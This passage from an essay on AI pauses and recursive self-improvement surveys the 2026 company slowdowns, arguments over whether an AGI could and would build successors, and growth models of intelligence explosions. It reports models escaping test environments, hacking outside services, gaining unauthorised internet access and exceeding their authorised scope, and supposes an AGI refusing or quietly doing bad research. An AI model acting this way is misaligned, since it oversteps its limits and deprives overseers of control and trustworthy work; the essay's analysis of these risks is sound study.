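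Very few organisations could land people on the Moon or fly a supersonic airliner, so a few decisions were enough to end each programme. But several companies in at least two countries can train advanced AI models. If the leading company stops, progress beyond its best model is delayed only until the runner-up catches up.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). By this rough estimate, a halt by the leading company would delay progress at the frontier by about a few months, and a halt by every American company would delay it by a year at most. The delay could be longer because followers learn partly by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger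 one, and they would have nothing new to copy during a halt. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argues that Chinese companies have already begun to fall behind because American ones have made distillation harder.

The number of builders also matters. Suppose each of five companies has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to stop, and each decides independently. The chance that all five stop is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 per cent. With ten companies it is about 11 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and independence is the weakest assumption, because a law or a frightening accident could stop every company at once, and each would find it easier to stop if it knew the others would.

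Competition can instead lead developers to continue because others do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence leads other companies to race as well. Amodei accepts that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, but thinks it can also pull its rivals towards safer practices. Governments add to the pressure, because OpenAI is probably right that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. A country that believes this would want strong proof that the others had stopped. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a very large programme to develop them for about two decades.

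### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

AI companies paused several times in 2026. None was trying to stop permanently, so the pauses are better evidence about how companies slow down than about whether a ban would hold.

OpenAI's August pause followed an incident in July in which its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research-cluster jobs in which its frontier models could execute code. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for doing well. OpenAI kept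 its largest planned run on hold for longer, but smaller training runs continued, partly to gather evidence that the safeguards worked. It restarted the largest run on 28 August and launched GPT-6 Astra six days later.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. They succeeded in some tests by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI repaired. The company said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

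The public found out about the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. On 30 November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. The problem with pausing unilaterally is that a company can measure how far the delay sets it back but can't easily see whether its rivals have paused too.

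OpenAI also withheld a finished product but continued the series. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra had followed by mid-November.

The calls for a general slowdown asked for less than a halt. "Pacing the Frontier" is an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, and in September Amodei (2026) adopted the phrase for his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and thought that even an extra year or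 two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. Neither the letter nor the essay stopped any work by itself.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that in November Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. Amodei attributed the delay of at least six weeks to a higher standard for security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), and said no incident had prompted it. Smaller experiments have continued, and UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and related work. In early December pretraining had not resumed, and Amodei had said he would extend the delay if security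 was not good enough by January.

It is hard to say how much this delayed. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, and *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts on that basis that the company postponed something. The delay did not interrupt sales, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

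The calls for a slowdown did not coincide with slower progress either. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate, based on internal data it reviewed between August and October, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year that included a six-week stop to all progress would still bring as much improvement as about 92 weeks at the old rate.

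Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day pause after training each model that advances the frontier. During the pause, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but it may use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would set a minimum time between generations but would not limit the number of generations.

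Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would be too short. The pause would partly serve to show China that the United States was serious, and he would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race to superintelligence, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

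## Could an AGI build its successor, and would it?

People did most of the work on the chess programs, airliners and AI models that followed earlier ones. There is a simple argument that an AGI could take this work over, and it doesn't rely on a base rate:

1. People built an AGI.
2. An AGI can do the intellectual work that people can do.
3. Therefore, an AGI can build another AGI.

### One mind and a research community

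The word "people" means something different in each premise. No single person could build an AGI, because it takes thousands of researchers and engineers, an industry that designs and makes chips, and decades of published research. An AGI matches people as individuals, so it doesn't follow that one AGI could build another alone.

The usual reply is that people can copy software. Hutter points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that once a mind exists as software, another copy requires only the memory to store it and the computing power to run it.

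By a rough estimate, there could be many copies. Suppose a company trains an AGI on 30 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in 100 days. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so the same chips could generate about 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. If a human researcher's thinking amounts to 10 tokens a second for eight hours a day, or about 29 million tokens in 100 days, the chips could do the thinking of about 3 million researchers.

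This estimate is probably far too high. Chips often generate text less efficiently than they train on it, and an AGI might need many more tokens than a person to solve the same problem. If the chips were a tenth as efficient and the AGI needed a hundred times as many tokens, the number of copies would fall to about 3,000. That is still enough to staff a large AI laboratory, although the copies would also need chips for their experiments.

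However, 3,000 copies of one researcher are less useful than 3,000 different researchers. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that recursive improvement needs diverse input, whereas today's AI agents are many instances of the same trained model. Suppose that any one researcher has a 1 per cent chance of thinking of a crucial idea. At least one of 1,000 independent researchers would almost certainly think of it, but 1,000 copies that all think alike would still have only a 1 per cent chance. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they could work from different instructions and remember different experiments. A company could also train several different AGIs.

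An AGI only has to match people at *nearly* all intellectual tasks, and the exceptions might include something essential to research. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers. The agents had to design and run the experiments and interpret the results, and the researchers who had written the papers graded their work. The agents managed the engineering but made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. The study covered only two cases, and its agents were not AGIs by any strict definition. Still, a machine with this weakness could write all the code for its successor but depend on people to decide what to try, even if it ran as thousands of copies, since they would all share the weakness.

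Copying an AGI's software doesn't produce chip factories, but the AGI would need its own factories only if it had to work without people. Copies working inside the company that built it could use the existing data centres, suppliers and training code. So the argument from ability works if the AGI is good at research, has plenty of computing power and can use human industry. It doesn't show that a single AGI could build another on its own.

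The mathematician John von Neumann considered a more abstract version of the problem in the 1940s. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts his idea that there is a critical level of complexity for machines that build machines. A machine below that level can build only things simpler than itself, while a machine above it can build others at least as complex, and the process can become "explosive". Von Neumann never defined complexity precisely, so we can't use his idea to determine whether an AGI would be above that level.

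Zhang and colleagues propose that a language model may need to be able to simulate its own workings before it can keep improving itself unaided. They find no evidence that current models can do this fully. Most current attempts at self-improvement level off after a few rounds, and even the most sophisticated depend on tests that people supply. But people would have built the first AGI without a complete description of their own brains, so building a successor can't require complete self-knowledge, though such knowledge may matter more for a machine that tries to edit itself.

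### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The argument from ability gets only as far as an equal. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tries to get from there to a machine far more intelligent than people. He uses three terms:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++** is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

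His argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is compatible with fairly gradual progress. Each premise is also qualified with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent machines, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

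Chalmers supports the premise that there will be AI partly with the evolutionary argument described earlier. He also argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would be an AI. Anyone who asks what would follow the first AGI has already granted this premise.

The premise that AI will lead to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because conceiving a baby more skilfully wouldn't make the baby more intelligent. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, since a more accurate simulation of an ordinary brain would still have only ordinary intelligence. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve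 the learning algorithm or train for longer.

Machine learning might stop producing better systems at about the human level. Models learn much of what they know from human writing, and developers may run short of it. Training on text from earlier models instead can cause model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety in the original data. But AlphaGo Zero far surpassed people at Go without learning from human games, so progress is most likely to stall in work that is harder to score than Go.

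Chalmers also considers whether humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or able to build their equals but nothing better. He finds both unlikely. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the limit of what is possible. The game programs in the previous section are further evidence for his view, and their slow progress through the human range suggests that "within decades" is a sensible timescale.

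This premise doesn't specify who does the work. Human engineers could extend the method that produced the first AGI even if the AGI contributed nothing, so the case for at least one successor doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement.

### The step from "better" to "ever better"

The last premise, from AI+ to AI++, does need machines to build machines. Chalmers supports it by induction. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its builder and better at designing intelligent machines. It can then build a machine more intelligent than any its builder could have built, and therefore more intelligent than itself. That machine can do the same, and so on until there is AI++.

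For each AI to design one more intelligent than itself, every gain in intelligence has to bring a large enough gain in design ability. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, which states that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its builder. If every later generation improves on the previous one by the same percentage, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original builder. If each percentage gain is instead half the previous one (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), no generation will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original builder. Every machine in both sequences builds a more intelligent successor, but only the sequence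 with a constant percentage gain leads to superintelligence.

There are also cases in between. If each generation added a tenth of the original builder's intelligence, there would be no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase would take 990 generations instead of 49.

Chalmers notes that the proportionality thesis may need to hold for only a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred, and for one type of system. His argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It could start from any ability that helps machines create others with more of the same ability, and programming is a plausible example. Other abilities would then improve only as far as they depend on programming, so machines might become extraordinary programmers without becoming much better at diplomacy.

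The induction sets no limit on how long each generation takes, so one could take a week or a century. Chalmers gets "soon after" from a separate assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

Hutter largely agrees with Chalmers but thinks speed and intelligence are easy to confuse. In a speed explosion, the computing power available to machines grows very rapidly. He argues that this would not necessarily make the machines more intelligent, so it need not produce an intelligence explosion.

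Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If its computers become a thousand times faster and everything in the simulation speeds up equally, the inhabitants notice no change except that the outside world seems to slow down. They make the same discoveries and mistakes, only sooner. If the owners use the extra computing power to add more inhabitants, each individual is no more intelligent than before. The society as a whole might be, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he sees no clear tendency for decisions to get better as more individuals take part.

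The extra computing power could also speed up the programs but not their surroundings. Each program can then think for longer before it acts, which should improve its decisions. But it gets less new information per hour of thought, and there may be a limit to how much thinking can make up for that. To an AI researcher running a thousand times faster than a person, a one-month experiment would seem to last 83 years.

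Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses it clearly does, because anyone can learn to play perfectly. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no computer can find it by searching every possible game. Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure runs from 0 to 1, and only an ideal agent that no real computer could run gets the highest score.

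A score with a ceiling can't explode, but changing the scale can make it look as if it does. Suppose a score I rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. On a new scale defined as 1/(1 − I), it would be 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months, and infinite at the end of the year. The machine and its achievements would be the same on both scales. Hutter doubts that humans are near the ceiling but can't rule it out.

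A speed explosion might have dramatic effects by itself. Chalmers points out that a large gain in speed with a limited gain in intelligence would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Machines no smarter than today's best scientists could do decades of theoretical work in a year if they didn't have to wait for experiments.

### Chollet's objection: brains need a civilisation

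The AI researcher François Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks that the current bottleneck is the environment rather than the brain, and that most human intelligence resides in civilisation. A genius born 20,000 years ago would not have built a computer. By the same reasoning, a machine that improved only its own "brain" would soon be limited by something else.

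Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, answered Chollet's essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that people who believe in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective, and that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have "magic" from the perspective of 1517.

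Chimpanzees raised in human homes have never become engineers, so the brain does matter. The comparison with 1517 is a weaker example because it arguably supports Chollet. Human brains have hardly changed in 500 years, and civilisation accounts for nearly all the difference between then and now.

Chollet's objection is strongest against an isolated program rewriting itself, and weaker against thousands of AGI copies inside an AI company, which would start with everything civilisation has already learned and could add to it. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expects intelligence to keep increasing as civilisation and AI advance, but at a linear pace, which is how he thinks science progresses. Linear growth would rule out an intelligence explosion but still allow a long line of successors.

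### Thorstad's objection: growth has to last

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more detailed case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that there is good reason to expect the sustained, accelerating growth that would make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Someone could accept his argument and still expect successors.

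He gives five reasons for doubt:

- A claim about such unusual growth needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time shrinks to almost nothing and the rest stays the same, the program is still only ten times as fast.
- Growth eventually meets physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy.
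- Intelligence seems to increase much more slowly than computing power.

Growth can also accelerate for a long time and then slow down. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations instead projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers wrote that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, a computer rather than nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large returns would continue through dozens of generations. The example also conflates intelligence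 with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that his advantage as a designer was small.

These are good criticisms. One anecdote can't support a claim about every future generation, and Chalmers says he is not offering a knockdown argument. He had already named diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. His best defence is that the thesis only has to hold for long enough, but showing that would still require evidence about many generations, which nobody has.

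Thorstad's claim about computing power is less convincing. He reports that exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. He adds that if intelligence had increased in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. But the Elo ratings used in chess and Go are a kind of logarithmic scale, on which equal steps multiply a player's expected score relative to an opponent's by the same factor. A steady rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in this ratio. Chalmers warned about this problem. If his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one, so the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

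The best reply to the point that ideas are getting harder to find is that growth models can include this and still produce explosive growth, because AI adds to the amount of research as well as benefiting from it. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion build in falling research productivity, and cites work by Tom Davidson and David Roodman. If each discovery takes twice as much work as the last but the number of AI researchers triples in the meantime, discoveries come faster. Sceptics therefore need to show that the difficulty grows faster than the research effort, and Thorstad doesn't attempt that calculation for AI researchers.

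### Would an AGI want a successor?

A machine that can build a more capable one might not want to. Chalmers and Hutter both think disinclination is the most likely obstacle, although Hutter doesn't consider it very likely. Here, a machine "wants" an outcome if it reliably chooses actions that bring it about, whether or not it has feelings.

The usual view is that an AGI would want to improve itself whatever its goal was. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Being smarter helps with almost anything, so an AI that can improve itself probably will. Being better at biology, for example, would help a machine find a malaria cure faster, whether its goal was to cure the disease or to make money from the cure. Philosophers call self-improvement an instrumental subgoal in such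 cases, because it is useful for reaching another goal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that whether a system pursues such subgoals depends on the system and the constraints it operates under.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AGI's incentives are more complicated than the usual view suggests. An AGI would face the same problem with its successor that people face with AI, because the new machine might not share its builder's goals. A more capable machine with different goals could be very hard to stop. Salib thinks it makes little difference whether the AGI builds a separate machine or edits its own code, because a new version with different goals will want to keep them and won't agree to change back. The AGI might be able to notice its goals drifting and stop in time, but he doubts it could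 do this without first solving interpretability (working out what goes on inside a system like itself).

Suppose an AGI expects to achieve 40 per cent of its goal on its own. A successor with the same goal would achieve 90 per cent of it, and one with a different goal would achieve none of it. If the AGI cares only about the expected result, it should build the successor only if the chance that the successor will have the same goal is above 40/90, or about 44 per cent.

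That threshold depends heavily on what would happen if the AGI held back. If it expects a rival to build a more capable machine anyway, it might expect to achieve only 10 per cent of its goal by holding back. It should then go ahead if the chance of success is above about 11 per cent. Competition could push a cautious AGI into building a successor it does not trust, just as it pushes companies.

Salib's argument also applies to some kinds of improvement more than others. An AGI that gets faster chips or makes more copies of itself probably keeps its goals, because it is still running the same program. Concern about preserving its goals would do little to prevent a speed explosion, even if it prevented an intelligence explosion. Some goals may also be easier to pass on than others. An AGI whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi could probably check whether its successor shared that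 goal, but one with complicated, human-like values might not be able to.

In an interview with Lawfare, Salib said that we should expect somewhat less danger if AIs can understand the risk of self-improvement before they can improve themselves. In the opposite order, an AI might build its successor before it saw any reason not to. An AGI might also not care what its successor wants, in which case it would have nothing to fear. If many AGIs existed, those willing to build successors would do so even if others refused. Chalmers notes that reluctant AGIs might prevent this if they came first and could control the others.

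Even if Salib is right about what an AGI would want, its owners may want it to build a successor. A commenter on *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects that if AIs become smart enough to improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. AI companies already use their models to help train new ones, and they don't need the models to want a successor. An AGI's reluctance would matter only if it could refuse, or could do bad research without anyone noticing. If it refused, its owners might retrain it, switch to a more cooperative model or go back to using human engineers.

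The people building AGI are themselves in the position Salib describes. They can't yet ensure that a machine more capable than they are will share their goals, but they are trying to build one anyway, partly because they expect their rivals to.

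## What would make each generation arrive faster than the last?

Chalmers argues for a succession of ever more intelligent machines, but his argument leaves open how long each one would take to build. A more capable machine can search for the next improvement faster, but that improvement may also be harder to find. Simple growth equations show which effect is stronger.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

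Let A stand for the capability of the best AI system, and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A grows, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year, however capable the system already is. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so growth is exponential. If p is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. If p is negative, each gain makes the next one slower.

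When p is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. After A has doubled, the next doubling requires a gain twice as large, but A is growing 2<sup>p</sup> times as fast, so that doubling takes 2<sup>1−p</sup> times as long. At p = 0.9 each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, and at p = 1.1 it takes about 7 per cent less time.

A difference of 7 per cent sounds small, but it compounds. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months in every case. Ten doublings make A about a thousand times as large:

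| | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thousandfold gain | 14 years | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| Second thousandfold gain | 28 years | 10 years | 3.7 years |
| Third thousandfold gain | 56 years | 10 years | 1.9 years |

At p = 1.1 the doublings take 12 months, 11.2 months, 10.4 months and so on. Although there are infinitely many doublings, their times add up to 12/(1 − 0.933), or about 179 months, so in the model A reaches infinity after about 15 years. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity, and growth that leads to one is singular growth.

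The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that the singularity moves further into the future as p falls towards 1 but doesn't disappear until p is exactly 1. If the first doubling takes a year and p is 1.01, A reaches infinity after about 145 years. But the first thousandfold gain takes 9.7 years, compared with 10 years under exponential growth. A singularity in a model can therefore make very little difference to people living through the first few decades.

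### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for research in 1995 that many recent models of AI progress use:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

In Jones's work, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β allows for ideas becoming harder to find, which economists call fishing out. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by about 29 per cent each time A doubles.

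Under Jones's equation, technology grows more slowly than exponentially if the number of human researchers stays fixed. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the population, and so in the number of researchers.

AI can supply researchers much faster than a growing population can. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a company gets from each unit of computing power. If the company devotes computing power C to research, its labour is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

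dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If C is constant, this is the growth equation above with p = 1 + λ − β. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 give p = 1.1. When software efficiency doubles, the company has twice as many AI researchers, which makes progress 52 per cent faster, but harder problems then cut that speed by 29 per cent. The net effect is a percentage growth rate about 7 per cent higher than before.

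Growth accelerates when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β. Researchers often write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, while p determines both whether it does and how sharply. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but p falls to 1.05 and each doubling takes only 3 per cent less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the singularity is 15 years away in the first case and 29 in the second.

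Different papers also use r for different quantities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses r for the exponent called p here, so an r of 1.1 in his paper can describe the same growth as an r of 1.2 elsewhere.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use a toy model to show when progress would speed up. One AGI writes a research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AGIs. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling instead requires 50% more papers than the last, the first three take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 8 months. Research gets harder in both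 cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by a smaller factor than the number of AGIs writing them.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and software efficiency takes a month to double the first time. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year.

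People and machines would probably share the research at first, and early progress might then give little warning of the acceleration to come. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models people who add to knowledge at a steady pace and computers that add more and more as knowledge makes them faster. For a long time knowledge rises in a straight line because people do nearly all the work. It then curves upwards, looks for a while like an ordinary exponential, and finally goes to infinity in a finite time, which is a singularity. Moravec thought he had been too optimistic about how quickly knowledge makes computers faster. When he assumed that speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential. The singularity returned when he assumed that the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, because total computing power then grows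 as the square of knowledge.

These models with AI labour measure how much work AI can do on given hardware, not how intelligent it is, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. He thinks nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion.

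### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>, growth whose percentage rate keeps rising always ends in a singularity. Ord points out that this is peculiar to equations that use a power of A. If dA/dt is instead proportional to A × log A, then A squares itself at regular intervals. If A starts at 2 and squares itself every year, it will be 4 after one year, 16 after two and 256 after three, and it will have more than 300 digits after ten. This growth is super-exponential because it eventually overtakes every exponential, but A is finite on every date.

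Ord gives a general test for a singularity. The time that A needs for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed of growth at that point. Adding up these times for all the gains from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

where f(A) is the speed of growth at level A. If the total is finite, A reaches infinity on a definite date. For A<sup>1.1</sup> the total is finite, and for A log A it is infinite. Moravec had found much the same thing in 2003. A function close to A log A gave him "vastly fast" growth without a singularity, and squaring the logarithm brought the singularity back.

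It isn't obvious why progress in AI would follow A log A, but Ord suggests one way it could. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes more productive in proportion to log A because they benefit from one another's work, their total output is proportional to A log A. But this relationship could easily break down if researchers duplicate work or new ideas become harder to find. Ord says that if research were a smooth, continuous process, this kind of growth would be little more than a footnote.

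### Generation time

AI research is not quite continuous, because a company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can do any of the research that leads to the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and his main result is that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

He compares the loop to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they stand 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are so short that treating the rise as continuous introduces little error. In AI research each step may last months or years, which would make the error enormous.

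If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A<sup>2</sup> a year, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If instead each generation takes a year and adds A<sup>2</sup> to the previous level, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and about 3.3 million after five years. That is extremely fast growth, but no rule for the size of the steps could produce a singularity, because only finitely many generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if generation times vary but never fall below some minimum.

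A singularity is possible only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the generations take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years.

Ord proves that singular growth requires two things, and that together they are enough:

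- The generation times must add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner covers infinitely many ever shorter distances in a finite time.
- Capability must eventually pass every finite level as the generations continue. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

A singularity requires both that the generation times have a finite total and that A grow without limit. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. The gains are enormous, but there is no singularity because the generation times don't shrink quickly enough to have a finite total. Now suppose the nth generation takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/n to A. This does produce a singularity, because the generation times total about 101 years and the sum of the additions, though each is small, has no upper limit.

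These two examples illustrate the theorem, but they also show how misleading the word "singularity" can be. After ten years, the process that leads to a singularity would have added only about 10 to A, while the other would have taken A beyond any number people could write out. The theorem sorts processes by what they do in the infinite long run, not by how much they would change the world in a decade.

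Ord also warns against using doubling time instead of generation time. If each generation takes a year but brings a larger percentage gain than the last, the average time per doubling falls towards zero. A forecaster could easily mistake this for an approaching singularity, although a fixed generation time rules one out.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

The idea that faster computers could speed up the development of even faster ones goes back at least to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's simplified version, computer speeds have been doubling every two years, and AI takes over all the research that keeps them doubling. The first doubling takes 2 years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to 4 years, at which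 point computer speed in the model becomes infinite.

Solomonoff's own calculation was more complicated because it included the money spent on AI. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years with human researchers alone, and every two years once AI adds an equal amount of research capacity. With a yearly budget that could buy enough AI, at starting prices, to match the whole human computer science community, the model reached infinity in under 5 years. With a tenth of that budget it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth, over 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore made the wait for the singularity less than five times as long, because cheaper computing made up for most of the missing money.

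Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, but that growth by a factor of at least 100 in 11 years seemed very likely.

Such a breakdown could come from a minimum generation time. Suppose that in Ord's version no generation can take less than a month, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and test new machines. The first five generations take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months altogether. Without the minimum, the infinitely many remaining generations would take another 1.5 months in total, but with it each of them takes a month.

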